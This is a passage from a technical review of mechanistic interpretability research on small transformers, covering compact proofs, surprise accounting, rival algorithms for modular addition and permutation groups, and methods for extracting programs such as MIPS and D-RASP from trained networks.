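The drop from 95% to 70% and below comes largely from errors that are each small. The matrix of attention scores is the product of four matrices. In its dominant pattern, the score depends only on the number being attended to. In the network studied most closely, this pattern is about 500 times as strong as the next one.

Removing the main patterns from each of the four matrices leaves remainders whose product looks like noise. Entries in the same row of this product differ by at most 1.85, which is harmless because the score rises by about 7 from each number to the next on the same scale. But checking this directly requires multiplying out the four matrices, which a short proof is meant to avoid.

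A method that needs less computation measures the overall size of each matrix and multiplies the four sizes, which are roughly 10, 4, 4 and 10. This shows only that the difference is at most 2,732. The scores from 0 to 63 span about 440, so a proof using this limit could not rule out that the noise decides every answer. The true difference is much smaller because the errors in the four matrices point in unrelated directions and mostly don't reinforce each other. A proof has to allow for the errors all lining up, unless it includes a reason why they don't.

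Gross and colleagues found better limits that still took little compute to calculate, and the proofs in the table use them. But they suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation for why such errors stay small. If so, a description could be short and nearly right even though every proof that it is nearly right is long.

### Addition as the area under a curve

Closer study sometimes reduces what a short description leaves out. Nanda and colleagues showed which waves enter and leave the addition network's MLP layer, but they established what the layer does with those waves by running it on every pair of inputs, so that part of their explanation was in effect a lookup table.

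Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, replaced the table with a formula. They used addition modulo 59 and fixed the attention to each of the two numbers at one half. The heads can then only average, so the MLP has to do all the multiplying. Each unit's output phase is double its input phase, as in the simpler network of He and colleagues. Instead of squaring the input, Yip and colleagues kept the real cut-off at zero and used the identity

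∫ relu(cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)) · cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ · cos(w(a+b−c)),

where the phase φ runs once around the circle. The right-hand side is the score from the Fourier algorithm. Each unit supplies one thin rectangle under the curve on the left: its phase gives the rectangle's position, its output gives the height, and the size of its weights gives the width. Adding up the units approximates the area. The contribution also carries a factor of |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is the same for all units of one frequency.

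A few units are enough for a rough result. For the right answer, the exact area is ⅔. Eight evenly spaced units would give between about 0.60 and 0.79, depending on the inputs, and sixteen between about 0.65 and 0.69. The trained network has 512 units for four key frequencies, and its average error is between 3% and 5% of the average size of the integral.

This account makes the layer much faster to check. One checks that the phases cover the circle well and that the output phases are double the input phases, which takes time proportional to the number of units, instead of running the layer on all pairs. The resulting guarantee is loose, bounding the error at 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any bound below 100% is informative about the layer, but the gap between the bound and the true error of 3% to 5% measures what the account still leaves out. Rectangles that are too high partly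 cancel others that are too low, and the researchers know no quick way to calculate by how much.

Every unit's main input frequency matched its main output frequency in 100 of 151 networks trained from different seeds. In another 27 networks, fewer than ten units failed to match.

This formula includes the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, which is close to zero for some pairs, so the right answer for those pairs should be hard to distinguish from the others. Yet the formula with this factor explained only 86% of the variance in the logits, while a plain sum of cos(w(a+b−c)) explained 98%. Yip and colleagues traced the difference to a weaker second wave in most units, at twice the main frequency. Its contribution is proportional to −cos(w(a−b)) · cos(w(a+b−c)), which supports the right answer for the pairs where the main wave is weak. Treating the second wave as noise would give a shorter program but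 a wrong account of how the network handles these pairs.

### Paying for an explanation in bits

Proof length and certified accuracy are in different units, so one cannot add them up. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* proposes a measure that counts both the explanation and the remainder in bits:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation.

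The first term counts the free choices in the explanation. The second measures how unlikely the observed behaviour still is, given the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight inputs. Its two halves take the same inputs, and a final OR gate joins them. The circuit looks random but outputs TRUE for all 256 possible inputs. Without an explanation, each output has one bit of surprise, the same as a coin landing heads.

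| Explanation | Bits for the explanation | Bits left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so using this fact reduces the description of each output to log₂(4/3), or 0.415, bits. The pattern of NOT gates makes the two halves of the circuit tend to disagree, which raises the chance of TRUE to 78%. Describing that pattern takes 15 bits and saves 15.08, a net saving of only 0.08 bits. Another 7 bits complete the explanation by specifying that one half computes the exact opposite of the other, so one of them is always TRUE and the OR gate always outputs TRUE.

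A trivial program that returns `True` computes the same function as the circuit. That program doesn't explain why these particular gates always produce `True`, but the explanation with a 23-bit total does. Surprise accounting takes the network as given, so its total is not the length of a program that could replace the network.

The same sum determines whether a lookup table counts as an explanation of a network that memorises facts. In ARC's view, the table is good enough if no other explanation has a lower total. A table may therefore be the best description available, and isn't in itself a failure of analysis.

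ARC supported the work on compact proofs but considers proofs too strict for large networks, because they must allow for every way the parts might interact. It prefers to assume that there is no structure beyond what someone has pointed out, and to revise the estimate when someone finds more. People reason this way when they expect about a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. ARC made such an estimate for the largest-of-four network, and it came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did because it approximated the errors instead of bounding them. However, an estimate of this kind can be wrong if some structure has gone unnoticed.

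### Proofs for a small language model

Researchers wrote the early compact proofs by hand for one kind of network at a time, such as networks trained to find the largest of four numbers or to compute group operations. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how, in principle, to obtain a proof for any network from a crosscoder. A crosscoder is a second network trained to describe the first network's activity across many layers with a single list of features, most of which are zero for any given input.

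The proof goes through the layers in order, multiplying the error so far by the most that each layer could stretch a difference, then adding the new error from that layer. If each of four layers could stretch a difference tenfold, an error of 0.01 before the first of them would add 100 to the final error bound. Interaction between features is one source of new error, because a layer's response to several features together differs from the sum of its responses to each one alone.

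The proof establishes nothing useful about TinyStories-Instruct-33M as a whole, a small language model that writes children's stories, but its bounds for a single MLP layer are informative. Current crosscoders have errors that are too large when the proof splits up the computation this way, and the researchers expect that other ways of splitting it can reduce these errors.

The interaction error was still useful as a training target, so how much a description leaves out depends partly on whether it was optimised to leave out less. In an ordinary crosscoder, the strongest feature at each MLP unit accounts for about 30% of the unit's total feature strength. Penalising the other features raised this to 60%, and the crosscoder reproduced the model's activity almost as well as before. In one test on the second layer that kept only the strongest feature at each unit, the penalised crosscoder retained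 63% of the performance it had with all its features, compared with 10% for the ordinary one.

### When the transformer is the shorter description

The length of a description also depends on its language. The invariance theorem limits how much the length can change between general-purpose programming languages, but it doesn't apply to notations that can't express every program. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) compares transformers with three such notations on the task of deciding which strings belong to a given set.

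A finite automaton reads a string one symbol at a time and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number of states. Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes strings by conditions such as "every b comes directly after an a". The third notation is a recurrent network whose numbers have limited precision. In the transformers studied, each head attends only to the position with the highest score.

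One example is the set of strings that count in binary from 0000 to 1111, with a letter and the sign # after each number. Each string has 16 blocks of six symbols, or 96 symbols in all. A transformer can check such a string by comparing each block with the one before, which an attention head finds by attending to the most recent #. An automaton that accepts at least one string must accept one with fewer symbols than it has states. Since every string in this set has 96 symbols, the automaton needs at least 97 states. With 20-bit numbers, it needs more than 23 million states, while the description of the transformer grows only modestly.

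The proof then places many such rows one after another, so that each row records the next value of a counter with 2ⁿ bits. The transformer's size grows at most polynomially with n, but the shortest string it accepts has at least 2 to the power 2ⁿ symbols, which is more than 10¹⁹ for n = 6. The smallest equivalent automaton is at least that large, and the smallest equivalent LTL formula or recurrent network grows exponentially with n. The gap is therefore reversed, with the transformer shorter than its equivalent in any of these notations.

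Any LTL formula can be converted into a transformer with at most polynomial growth in size, so LTL has no comparable advantage over transformers. But automata sometimes do better than transformers. A two-state automaton can recognise strings made up of an even number of a's, which no transformer of this type can do. Even for sets that both can recognise, the best known method of converting an automaton into a transformer can make the description exponentially longer.

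Short descriptions of this kind are hard to check. Bergsträßer and colleagues prove that deciding whether two transformers of the type they study accept the same strings is EXPSPACE-complete, and such problems are believed to take doubly exponential time in the worst case. Anyone who compiles a recovered program and tries to prove that it matches a network on strings of every length could face this problem.

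These results cover what transformers can express. The paper leaves open whether training can find such compact transformers and how compact ordinary softmax transformers can be. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026) notes that multiplying the scores by a large constant, as Tracr does, can in principle make softmax imitate hard attention. It adds that results about expressive power overestimate what transformers learn.

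### What an advocate of short programs can reply

The transformers in the succinctness proof come from programs in B-RASP, a relative of RASP that works only with true and false, and those programs are also of polynomial size. So the proof shows that automata and LTL are poor languages for describing transformers, but it gives no example of a transformer much shorter than its RASP program.

An advocate can also argue that a description need not reproduce everything. The unexplained 5% of the addition network's logits acted as noise on unseen pairs, so there is no reason for a program to copy it. The numerical-integration work is a reason for caution, because the second wave looked equally dispensable until someone found its purpose.

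The loose guarantees are weaker evidence against short programs than they may appear, because they measure how much someone could prove with little computation. The program `max(x)` agrees with the average network on 99.92% of inputs whichever proof one chooses, and it stays just as short even if showing that it fits takes a long proof.

The list of exceptions is harder to dismiss, since without it `max(x)` does not describe the network's function. The advocate can accept a tolerance and claim only that a short program gives nearly all the answers. The same tolerance must then apply to the weights, so one may round or prune them until the network makes a similar number of additional mistakes. But even at one bit per weight, the weights would take 8,320 bits, about 170 times as many as `max(x)`.

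## One function, several recovered programs

The expression (a+b)%113 matches the addition network's output on every input, but the weights implement a different program. Experiments on addition, permutations and brackets suggest that training doesn't always find the same mechanism for a given function, so knowing the function isn't enough to predict the mechanism.

### Clocks and pizzas

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 59. They use the name "clock" for the algorithm Nanda and colleagues had found, in which attention heads help multiply the coordinates of a and b. When Zhong and colleagues fixed the attention so that a and b always received equal weight, the network learned a different algorithm, which they call the "pizza".

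The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the dial instead of adding their angles. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints between 1 and 5 and between 2 and 4 lie in the direction of 3. The midpoints between 7 and 11 and between 8 and 10 lie in the opposite direction, towards 9. All four pairs add up to 6 modulo 12, and all four midpoints lie on one line through the centre. Every other sum has its own line, so the network can find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The points closest to a given line form two opposite slices of the circle, which give the algorithm its name.

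In coordinates, with w = 2πk/59 for frequency k, the midpoint is

cos(w(a−b)/2) · (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).

This contains half the angle that the network needs, and the factor in front can be negative. Absolute values solve both problems, because |cos t| − |sin t| is within 0.17 of cos 2t for every angle t. They are also easy for an MLP layer to produce, since |x| = relu(x) + relu(−x). The score of a candidate c is then approximately

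|cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c)).

The clock's score is the second factor alone. The first factor is zero when a and b are exactly opposite each other on the dial. On a clock face, for example, the midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are different. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some pairs come close.

To tell the algorithms apart, Zhong and colleagues reduced a network's embedding to one circle at a time. The fixed-attention network's accuracy then fell to zero for certain values of a−b, while the ordinary network's accuracy did not depend on a−b. In the reduced fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in the scores and the clock formula about 75%.

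Zhong and colleagues also varied a setting called the attention rate, α, which mixes the attention that the network computes (weighted by α) with constant attention (weighted by 1 − α). Low values of α led to the pizza algorithm and high values to the clock algorithm, with a sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed a higher α to learn the clock algorithm, probably because extra width helps the linear layers more than it helps attention. By a strict test, only 34% of the one-layer transformers and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers had circular embeddings. Other networks placed the numbers on lines or complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later analysis.

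A network's scores are an unreliable guide to its algorithm. Yip and colleagues' network also had fixed attention, so it should look like a pizza, but the clock formula fitted its scores better because of the second wave in most of its units. Zhong and colleagues had seen such waves too, but thought they had little influence on the finished network's predictions.

### Multiplying matrices or sorting permutations into cosets

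Addition modulo 113 defines a group, a set with a rule for combining any two elements where every combination can be undone. Another group consists of the 120 permutations of five objects, which are combined by carrying out one after the other. If the permutations are stored as lists, the Python expression `[a[i]for i in b]` combines them in 128 bits. A lookup table for all 14,400 pairs takes about 99,000 bits.

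In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks with one hidden layer on this task and proposed one algorithm for all finite groups. It uses representations, which assign a matrix to every element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of the dial. For permutations of five objects, one representation assigns 1 to permutations that take an even number of swaps and −1 to those that take an odd number. Another, the standard representation, uses 4 × 4 matrices.

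The proposed algorithm looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and multiplies the result by the inverse of the matrix for a candidate c. The candidate's score is the trace of the final product, which is the sum of the numbers on its diagonal. The score is largest when c is right, because the product is then the identity matrix. For rotations, the trace is 2·cos(w(a+b−c)), so the Fourier algorithm is a special case.

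In the network that Chughtai and colleagues studied most closely, the traces of just these two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the scores. Using only this part of the scores reduced the test loss by 70%. Networks with other random seeds used other sets of representations. The researchers concluded that networks learn circuits from a shared family, but that which ones they learn is somewhat arbitrary.

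Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. In their networks, the input to nearly every hidden unit depended on only one fact about each permutation, such as where it sends the object 1. The permutations that share such a fact form a coset.

One kind of unit helps determine whether the combined permutation sends 1 to 5. Suppose the first permutation sends 1 to place m, and the second sends place n to 5. The combination sends 1 to 5 exactly when m = n. In Stander and colleagues' example, the five places have the values 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4, and the unit subtracts the value of n from the value of m and replaces a negative result with zero. For m = 2 and n = 4, it outputs 2 − (−2) = 4. The combination therefore cannot send 1 to 5, and the output weights lower the score of every candidate permutation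 that does. An output of zero can mean either that m = n or that the difference was negative, so another unit subtracts in the opposite order. The 25 pairs of starting place and destination together identify the permutation.

This account involves no matrix multiplication, but it predicts much the same scores. In the standard representation, the trace for a candidate c is one less than the number of objects that c and the correct answer send to the same place. The correct answer matches on all five objects, so its trace is 4, while any other candidate matches on at most three, so its trace is at most 2. A network that counts shared cosets therefore produces scores that look like traces.

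Stander and colleagues looked for matrix products in the hidden layer and found only the products of 1 and −1. They also replaced the cut-off at zero with an absolute value. If the coset account is right, each unit can then do what previously took two, so the network should improve. The average loss over 128 networks fell from 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ to 3.7 × 10⁻¹³, an improvement the matrix account does not predict.

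### A proof that fits half the networks

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that each team had described part of the same structure. For permutations of four objects, one representation consists of the matrices that rotate or reflect a tetrahedron onto itself, which only rearranges its four corners. For five objects, the standard representation similarly rearranges five evenly spaced points in four dimensions.

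Wu and colleagues found that each hidden unit belongs to a pair of such points. The unit's input weights are combinations of matrix entries, as Chughtai and colleagues had found. But these weights depend only on where the matrix sends one point, so they are the same for all permutations in a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found. Wu and colleagues also specified the output weights and how the units combine, which the earlier work had left partly open.

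This extra detail made the account testable by compact proof, the method Gross and colleagues had used on networks that find the largest of four numbers. For each network, Wu and colleagues built an idealised version that follows the account exactly. Because this version is symmetric, a single run checks it on all 14,400 pairs. They then calculated a limit on how far the real network's scores could be from the idealised ones.

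They applied the method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects. The proofs took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running the network on every pair, and certified at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks. Proofs based on the coset account alone certified 0% accuracy for every network. This shows that the account left much unspecified, but it doesn't refute the account, since a proof can fail because its worst-case assumptions are too pessimistic.

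The new proofs also certified nothing for about half the networks. Many of these networks did not fit the account. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points, and in others, a vector that the account requires all units to share differed between them. All 100 networks had the features that the two earlier teams described, so those features were not enough to identify the mechanism. Networks with the same architecture, trained on the same task, had learned different mechanisms.

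Wu and colleagues also repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset account cannot be true, and the results went in the same direction. The interventions could have refuted the coset account, but the original results support it less than they seemed to.

### One template for all addition networks?

The different mechanisms may still be versions of a single, more abstract algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* proposes one based on the Chinese remainder theorem, which reconstructs a number from its remainders after division by smaller numbers. For example, the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. The theorem applies here because 91 = 7 × 13, and 7 and 13 have no common divisor other than 1. A prime modulus such as 59 cannot be split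 this way.

The researchers propose that networks do something similar with approximate remainders. With modulus 66 and frequency 11, the dial has only six distinct positions, and numbers that leave the same remainder after division by 6 share a position and form an exact coset. With modulus 67, every number has its own position, but a unit still responds to a set of numbers that are close together on the dial, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Each unit narrows the answer down to one such set. Units with different frequencies narrow it down to different sets, and only the right answer belongs to all of them.

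The evidence covers clocks, pizzas and networks without attention, with one to four layers. In the first layer, a single wave in a and a matching wave in b describe nearly every unit well. Replacing units with their fitted waves kept test accuracy at 100% over a wide range of training settings, although the later layers of transformers also needed waves in a+b. The number of frequencies grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in all three kinds.

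Most of this evidence would also fit the older accounts, which use waves at a few frequencies. Networks trained with modulus 66 gave more specific evidence, because they favoured the frequencies that produce exact cosets. Many of them learned only one such frequency, alongside others that do not divide the modulus, although the researchers had expected them to use the exact theorem. The extension to permutations is a conjecture that relies on Stander and colleagues' results.

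The template fits both the clock and the pizza because it doesn't specify how a unit produces its response. The researchers compare this to a search algorithm that one programmer implements with a linked list and another with a queue. The template therefore cannot predict that reducing a pizza to one circle will destroy its accuracy at certain values of a−b. In *On the geometry and topology of representations*, an overlapping team (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025) compared whole groups of units across hundreds of circuits. They argue more strongly that networks with fixed and trainable attention implement the same algorithm, through representations with equivalent geometry. The question remains open, and *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) still cites the pizza as evidence that one task can have several algorithms.

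### Matching brackets with almost any attention pattern

When a transformer uses an unfamiliar mechanism, even the parts that look easiest to read can be misleading. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023), Wen, Liu and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on correctly nested brackets. After `[()`, for example, the only closing bracket allowed is `]`. A programmer would keep a stack of open brackets, so one might expect an attention head to look for the last unmatched opening bracket.

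The network does not need such a head. Suppose the first layer labels every bracket with its type and depth. Wen and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the second layer can predict perfectly at every length only if each matched pair of brackets has no net effect on its attention output. One way to achieve this is to attend equally to every position and give the two brackets of a pair opposite values. In `[()`, the round brackets then cancel, leaving only the square one's contribution in the attention output passed to the MLP layer. Networks with completely uniform attention learned the task with over 99% accuracy.

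Ordinary training produced widely varying attention patterns. Wen and colleagues compared 40 networks, all at least 97% accurate, that started from different random weights. On the same string of brackets, the average squared difference between two networks' attention patterns was about 2.2, not far below the 2.85 measured for purely random patterns. When the researchers fixed the first layer's output to one particular encoding of bracket type and depth, the difference fell to 0.24, so the variety depends partly on how much freedom the architecture allows.

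A single weight matrix can be just as uninformative. Wen and colleagues prove that deleting weights from a large enough random transformer can produce approximations of any two smaller transformers, with any chosen matrix identical in both. Someone who examined only that matrix could not tell the two approximations apart.

The bracket networks agree on strings of the length they were trained on, but may compute different functions on longer ones. They performed far worse on strings about 16 times as long. Adding a penalty for violating the cancellation rule improved their results, which suggests that ordinary training had found only an approximation to the general method.

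### Comparing networks without writing down the program

One may be able to tell whether two networks use the same program without knowing what either program is. Sun and Toneva propose a test that makes variants of each network by changing only components that do not matter for its answers. It then checks whether two variants of the same network have more similar internal activity than two variants of different networks. If the networks share a mechanism, each kind of pair should be the more similar one about half the time, which gives a score of 1. If variants of the same network are always more similar, the score is 0.

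The test was run on 600 networks for recognising lists that contain each number from 1 to 10 once. The networks were made from six programs, four of which sort the list first and two of which count duplicates. Pairs of networks made from the same program scored high. Pairs from different sorting programs averaged 0.43, and pairs from a sorting program and a counting program averaged 0.01, so the test also detects partial similarity.

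The test gave plausible results for two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, on completing sentences like the one about John, Mary and the drink. Other researchers had already found that the two families use different mechanisms to complete these sentences. The scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them, although two pairs of models from different families scored higher, which Sun and Toneva could not explain. The test requires someone to identify the unimportant components first, and a high score doesn't show what the shared program is.

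### A lower limit that all the programs share

A complete description of how a network computes a function is also a program for that function, so it can't be shorter than the function's shortest program. This lower limit is the same for every network that computes the function. For addition modulo 59, it is at most 64 bits, the length of (a+b)%59 in a language with that operator. The descriptions of the mechanisms are all longer, by different amounts.

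The following program is a simplified pizza with the three main frequencies of Zhong and colleagues' fixed-attention network:

```
s=lambda k,x:(cos(2*pi*k*x/59),sin(2*pi*k*x/59))
def f(a,b):
 L=[0]*59
 for k in 3,17,44:
  p,q=s(k,a);r,t=s(k,b)
  u=p+r;v=q+t
  for c in range(59):
   y,z=s(k,c/2);L[c]+=abs(u*y+v*z)-abs(v*y-u*z)
 return L.index(max(L))
```

The pizza program has 221 characters, or 1,768 bits. A clock program written in the same style has 209 characters, or 1,672 bits. Their lengths differ little, but adding the pizza's second waves or an account of irregular units would make a larger difference.

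The differences can be larger for permutations. According to Wu and colleagues, a circuit based on the standard representation needs at least 25 units, one for each pair of its five points. A closely related representation also uses 4 × 4 matrices but rearranges at least ten points, so its circuit needs 100 units. Networks learn the smaller circuit much more often, which fits the view that training favours short programs. But they sometimes learn the larger one, so the function does not determine the length of the mechanism.

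### How to tell which program is right

Rival programs can produce the same answers and very similar scores, so telling them apart requires changing the network in a way that should give different results under each program. Reducing the embedding to one circle is such a change for the clock and the pizza. The test should also fail on a network known to use a different program. This check weakened the case for the coset account. Networks trained to follow a chosen program, such as those of Gupta and colleagues, could serve as controls for other tasks.

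The most convincing result would be a program that assigns a role to every unit, with a proof that the real network stays close enough to the program to give nearly all the same answers. The proof should also take less work than running every input, since running every input would check the answers without using the program. Wu and colleagues came close to this for 45 of their 100 networks. A program that also predicted which inputs a network gets wrong would be better still, because programs that give the same right answers can make different mistakes.

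## Extracting programs from trained transformers automatically

Two teams analyzed permutation networks by hand and arrived at two different algorithms. An analyst tends to notice familiar structures, such as sines, matrix products or cosets, and may miss an algorithm that nobody has thought of. Automatic extraction reduces this risk but does not remove it, because someone still has to choose the programming language and its building blocks.

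### Learning to reverse a compiler

Tracr can compile any number of known programs into transformers, and another network can be trained on these pairs to translate weights back into code. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, tried this with about 533,000 randomly generated RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines. Their decompiler is a transformer adapted from OpenAI's speech-to-text system Whisper. It reads the compiled weights one matrix at a time and writes each line of the program in four pieces.

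They tested the decompiler on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In one test, it was given the correct pieces of the program that came before each piece it had to write. In the other, it was given the pieces it had already written instead.

| Result | Given the correct beginning | Working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Same answers as the original | 41% | 73% |
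| Compiles without error | 60% | 91% |

The headline figures, over 30% exact and over 70% equivalent, therefore come from different tests. The test in which the decompiler works alone is more realistic, since someone who has only the weights cannot supply the correct beginning. Thurnherr and Riesen suggest that the decompiler gave more equivalent programs in this test because it could stay consistent with its own earlier choices. In one case, the original and the copy differed only in using `abs(x)` versus `x if x > 0 else 0`, which give the same result here because x was a count and could not be negative.

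About 60% of the sampled random programs gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, so functional equivalence is probably easier to achieve here than for programs written for a purpose. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many weights as the networks it can decompile. Most importantly, Thurnherr and Riesen point out that compiled weights are mostly zero, unlike trained weights. Their experiment shows that a network can learn to recover programs from compiled weights, but each compiled network was certain to have a short program because it was made from one.

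### Programs from recurrent networks

In *Opening the AI black box*, Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) used a method called MIPS (mechanistic-interpretability-based program synthesis) to extract Python programs from networks that had learned their tasks by ordinary training. The networks were recurrent, like those in *AlgZoo*.

One network learned to add two binary numbers, reading one bit of each at every step. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that does the task perfectly, and then records its hidden states on many inputs. For binary addition, these states form four tight clusters, which is enough to encode two bits. MIPS tries all 24 ways of labelling the clusters 00, 01, 10 and 11. Each labelling turns the network into a lookup table from old bits and inputs to new bits, and MIPS looks for short formulas that reproduce the table. It keeps the labelling with the shortest program,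 which here has these two lines at its centre:

```
next_a = b ^ c ^ d
next_b = b+c+d>1
```

The inputs are c and d, the output bit is a, and b is the carry. The symbol ^ gives 1 when an odd number of the bits are 1. The program does ordinary addition with carrying, and the researchers used a verification tool to prove it correct for all binary numbers.

MIPS also rewrites the weights in simpler coordinates before it looks for formulas. For a network that adds up the last five numbers, the resulting program stores five numbers, shifts them by one place at each step and returns their sum. Without the rewriting, the program for this task contains lines such as `next_b = b-c-d-e+x+480`. The extra terms come from the arbitrary coordinates in which the network stored its numbers. Similarly, rotating a transformer's residual stream changes its weights without changing its outputs.

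MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks. Michaud and colleagues had already dropped tasks that their networks could not learn perfectly, so the 30 failures occurred during extraction. Some of those tasks have short rules, such as finding the largest number so far or keeping a running total modulo 4. In some cases, noise in the hidden states put a few wrong entries into the lookup table, and the search for a formula failed even though a person could have guessed the rule. Other networks stored continuous quantities, which MIPS cannot handle. Because many failures came from specific limitations of the method, a failed extraction was only weak evidence that no short program existed.

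### Transformers built to be readable

Researchers can also change the transformer to make it easy to read. In *Learning Transformer Programs* (2023), Friedman, Wettig and Chen trained transformers under constraints that let them be converted directly into code. In *Weights to Code* (2026), Zhang, Bi and colleagues say the variables in those programs are typically limited to a finite set of values, and propose the Discrete Transformer, a design for real numbers.

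The model's residual stream is a list of separate numbers. Each component appends a new number instead of adding a vector to the existing ones, so nothing overlaps. An attention head copies one number from one position. The MLP consists of small units that typically take two numbers each and return one. Early in training, the heads and units can mix many inputs, but a gradually falling "temperature" forces each to settle on definite choices.

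To extract the program, the researchers check whether each head always attends to the position a fixed number of places back, or always to the largest or smallest number in a recent window. For each MLP unit, they use symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of inputs and outputs. One network's task was to detect whether exactly one of the last two bits, x and y, is 1. The extracted code has coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to x + y − 2xy, which is 0 when the bits are equal and 1 when they differ.

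The extracted programs had an accuracy of 1.00 on 20 of 24 tasks with whole-number answers, compared with 21 for MIPS. They also closely fitted five tasks with continuous values, such as computing a moving average, that MIPS cannot do. Zhang and colleagues left out tasks with rules that their formula search could not express, such as recognising palindromes, so the success rate applies only to tasks that suit the method.

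When the task was to return the larger of the last two numbers, the network usually computed y + relu(x − y). After the researchers removed the MLP units, the network instead learned to find the larger number by attention and copy it. The architecture determined which of two equivalent programs they extracted, so success with these networks shows that training can find short programs when the design allows few alternatives, but not what an ordinary transformer would learn.

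### Rewriting an ordinary transformer as a program

In *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, Huang, Bakalova and colleagues trained small GPT-2-style transformers by standard methods. They then looked for the short programs that, according to the length-generalisation conjecture, should be inside the transformers that can handle inputs longer than those used in training.

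Their language, D-RASP, has the same main operations as RASP but follows the transformer more closely. A selector gives each pair of positions a score instead of just selecting it or not, and `aggregate` applies a softmax to the scores before averaging. A program may also contain any matrix or any function of the values at one position. D-RASP starts with two variables: `token`, with one dimension for each possible symbol, and `pos`, with one for each possible position.

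The translation relies on multiplying out sums. At the start, the residual stream is a token vector plus a position vector. A head's attention score is a product of two such sums, one for the query and one for the key, so it splits into four terms, just as (a+b)(c+d) does. In the term that pairs tokens with tokens, the embedding, query and key matrices combine into

Eᵀ · Qᵀ · K · E,

where E is the token embedding and Q and K are the head's query and key matrices. The product has one row and one column for each symbol, and its entries show how strongly each symbol attends to each other symbol. The stream's own dimensions have disappeared, so rotating the stream would leave this matrix unchanged.

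A transformer with one layer and one head becomes a 13-line program. Four lines compute the terms of the attention score, two average the tokens and the positions, and one applies the MLP. Five more convert the variables into logits, and the last line adds the logits and applies the softmax.

GPT-2's layer normalisation does not fit this scheme. It divides the stream by a measure of its spread before each layer, and the divisor changes with the input, so the sums no longer separate neatly. The researchers replace the varying divisor with constants and check whether the network still gives the same answers. They prove that the translation is exact if this replacement changes nothing.

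The exact program grows exponentially with the number of layers. Each head makes an averaged copy of every existing variable, so four heads multiply the number of variables by five. Splitting the MLP into a separate function for each variable then doubles that number. A network with four layers and four heads per layer goes from 2 variables to 20, 200, 2,000 and finally 20,000. Each head also needs a selector for every pair of variables. The last layer starts with 2,000 variables, so its selectors alone take 4 × 2,000², or 16 million, lines. The full program has 16,201,616 lines, compared with 56 for a one-layer network with four heads.

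### From 16 million lines to three

Most of these lines are unnecessary in networks that generalise to longer inputs. To find out which, the researchers put a trainable switch on every connection. A switched-off connection passes on the same fixed vector for every input. Training rewards switching connections off but penalises changes in the network's output probabilities. It starts with whole components, then moves to the paths between them, and finally to the pairs of queries and keys, which avoids having to write out all 16 million lines.

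Huang and colleagues repeat this with different penalties and keep the shortest program with a match accuracy of at least 90%. This threshold is harder to meet on tasks with long answers, because a single difference anywhere in the answer counts as a mismatch.

The last step replaces matrices and functions with named ones from a library if the program still matches well enough afterwards. For example, `k==q` stands for a matrix that selects equal symbols. If nothing in the library fits, the method pushes the entries of a matrix towards zero or other whole numbers to make it easier to read.

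Two of the networks had to find the most frequent letter in a string. One had a single layer and the other had four, and their exact translations were the programs of 56 and 16,201,616 lines. Both ended up as the same three lines, shown here without the special treatment of start and separator symbols:

```
a1=aggregate(s=[],v=token)
logits1=project(inp=a1,op=(inp==out))
prediction=softmax(logits1)
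```

The first line has no selector, so it averages over all positions, which gives each letter's share of the string. The second line uses these shares as the logits, so the most frequent letter gets the highest logit. The final programs, with all named parts in place, matched the one-layer network on 99% of inputs and the four-layer network on 100%.

The program has 92 characters, or 736 bits. If the MLP layers have the usual GPT-2 width, the four layers contain about 3.1 million weights, or 100 million bits. The drop from 16 million lines to three is a poor measure of this difference, because all 16 million lines are built from the same 3.1 million weights. There are so many lines only because the translation spells out every path through the network.

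### A program for copying

Another network learned to copy a list of numbers in which no number appears twice. After the input 14, 23, 6, 9 and a separator, it has to write 14, 23, 6, 9 and an end symbol. The extracted program, again slightly simplified, has seven lines:

```
s1 = select(q=pos, k=pos, op=(k==q-1))
a1 = aggregate(s=s1, v=token)
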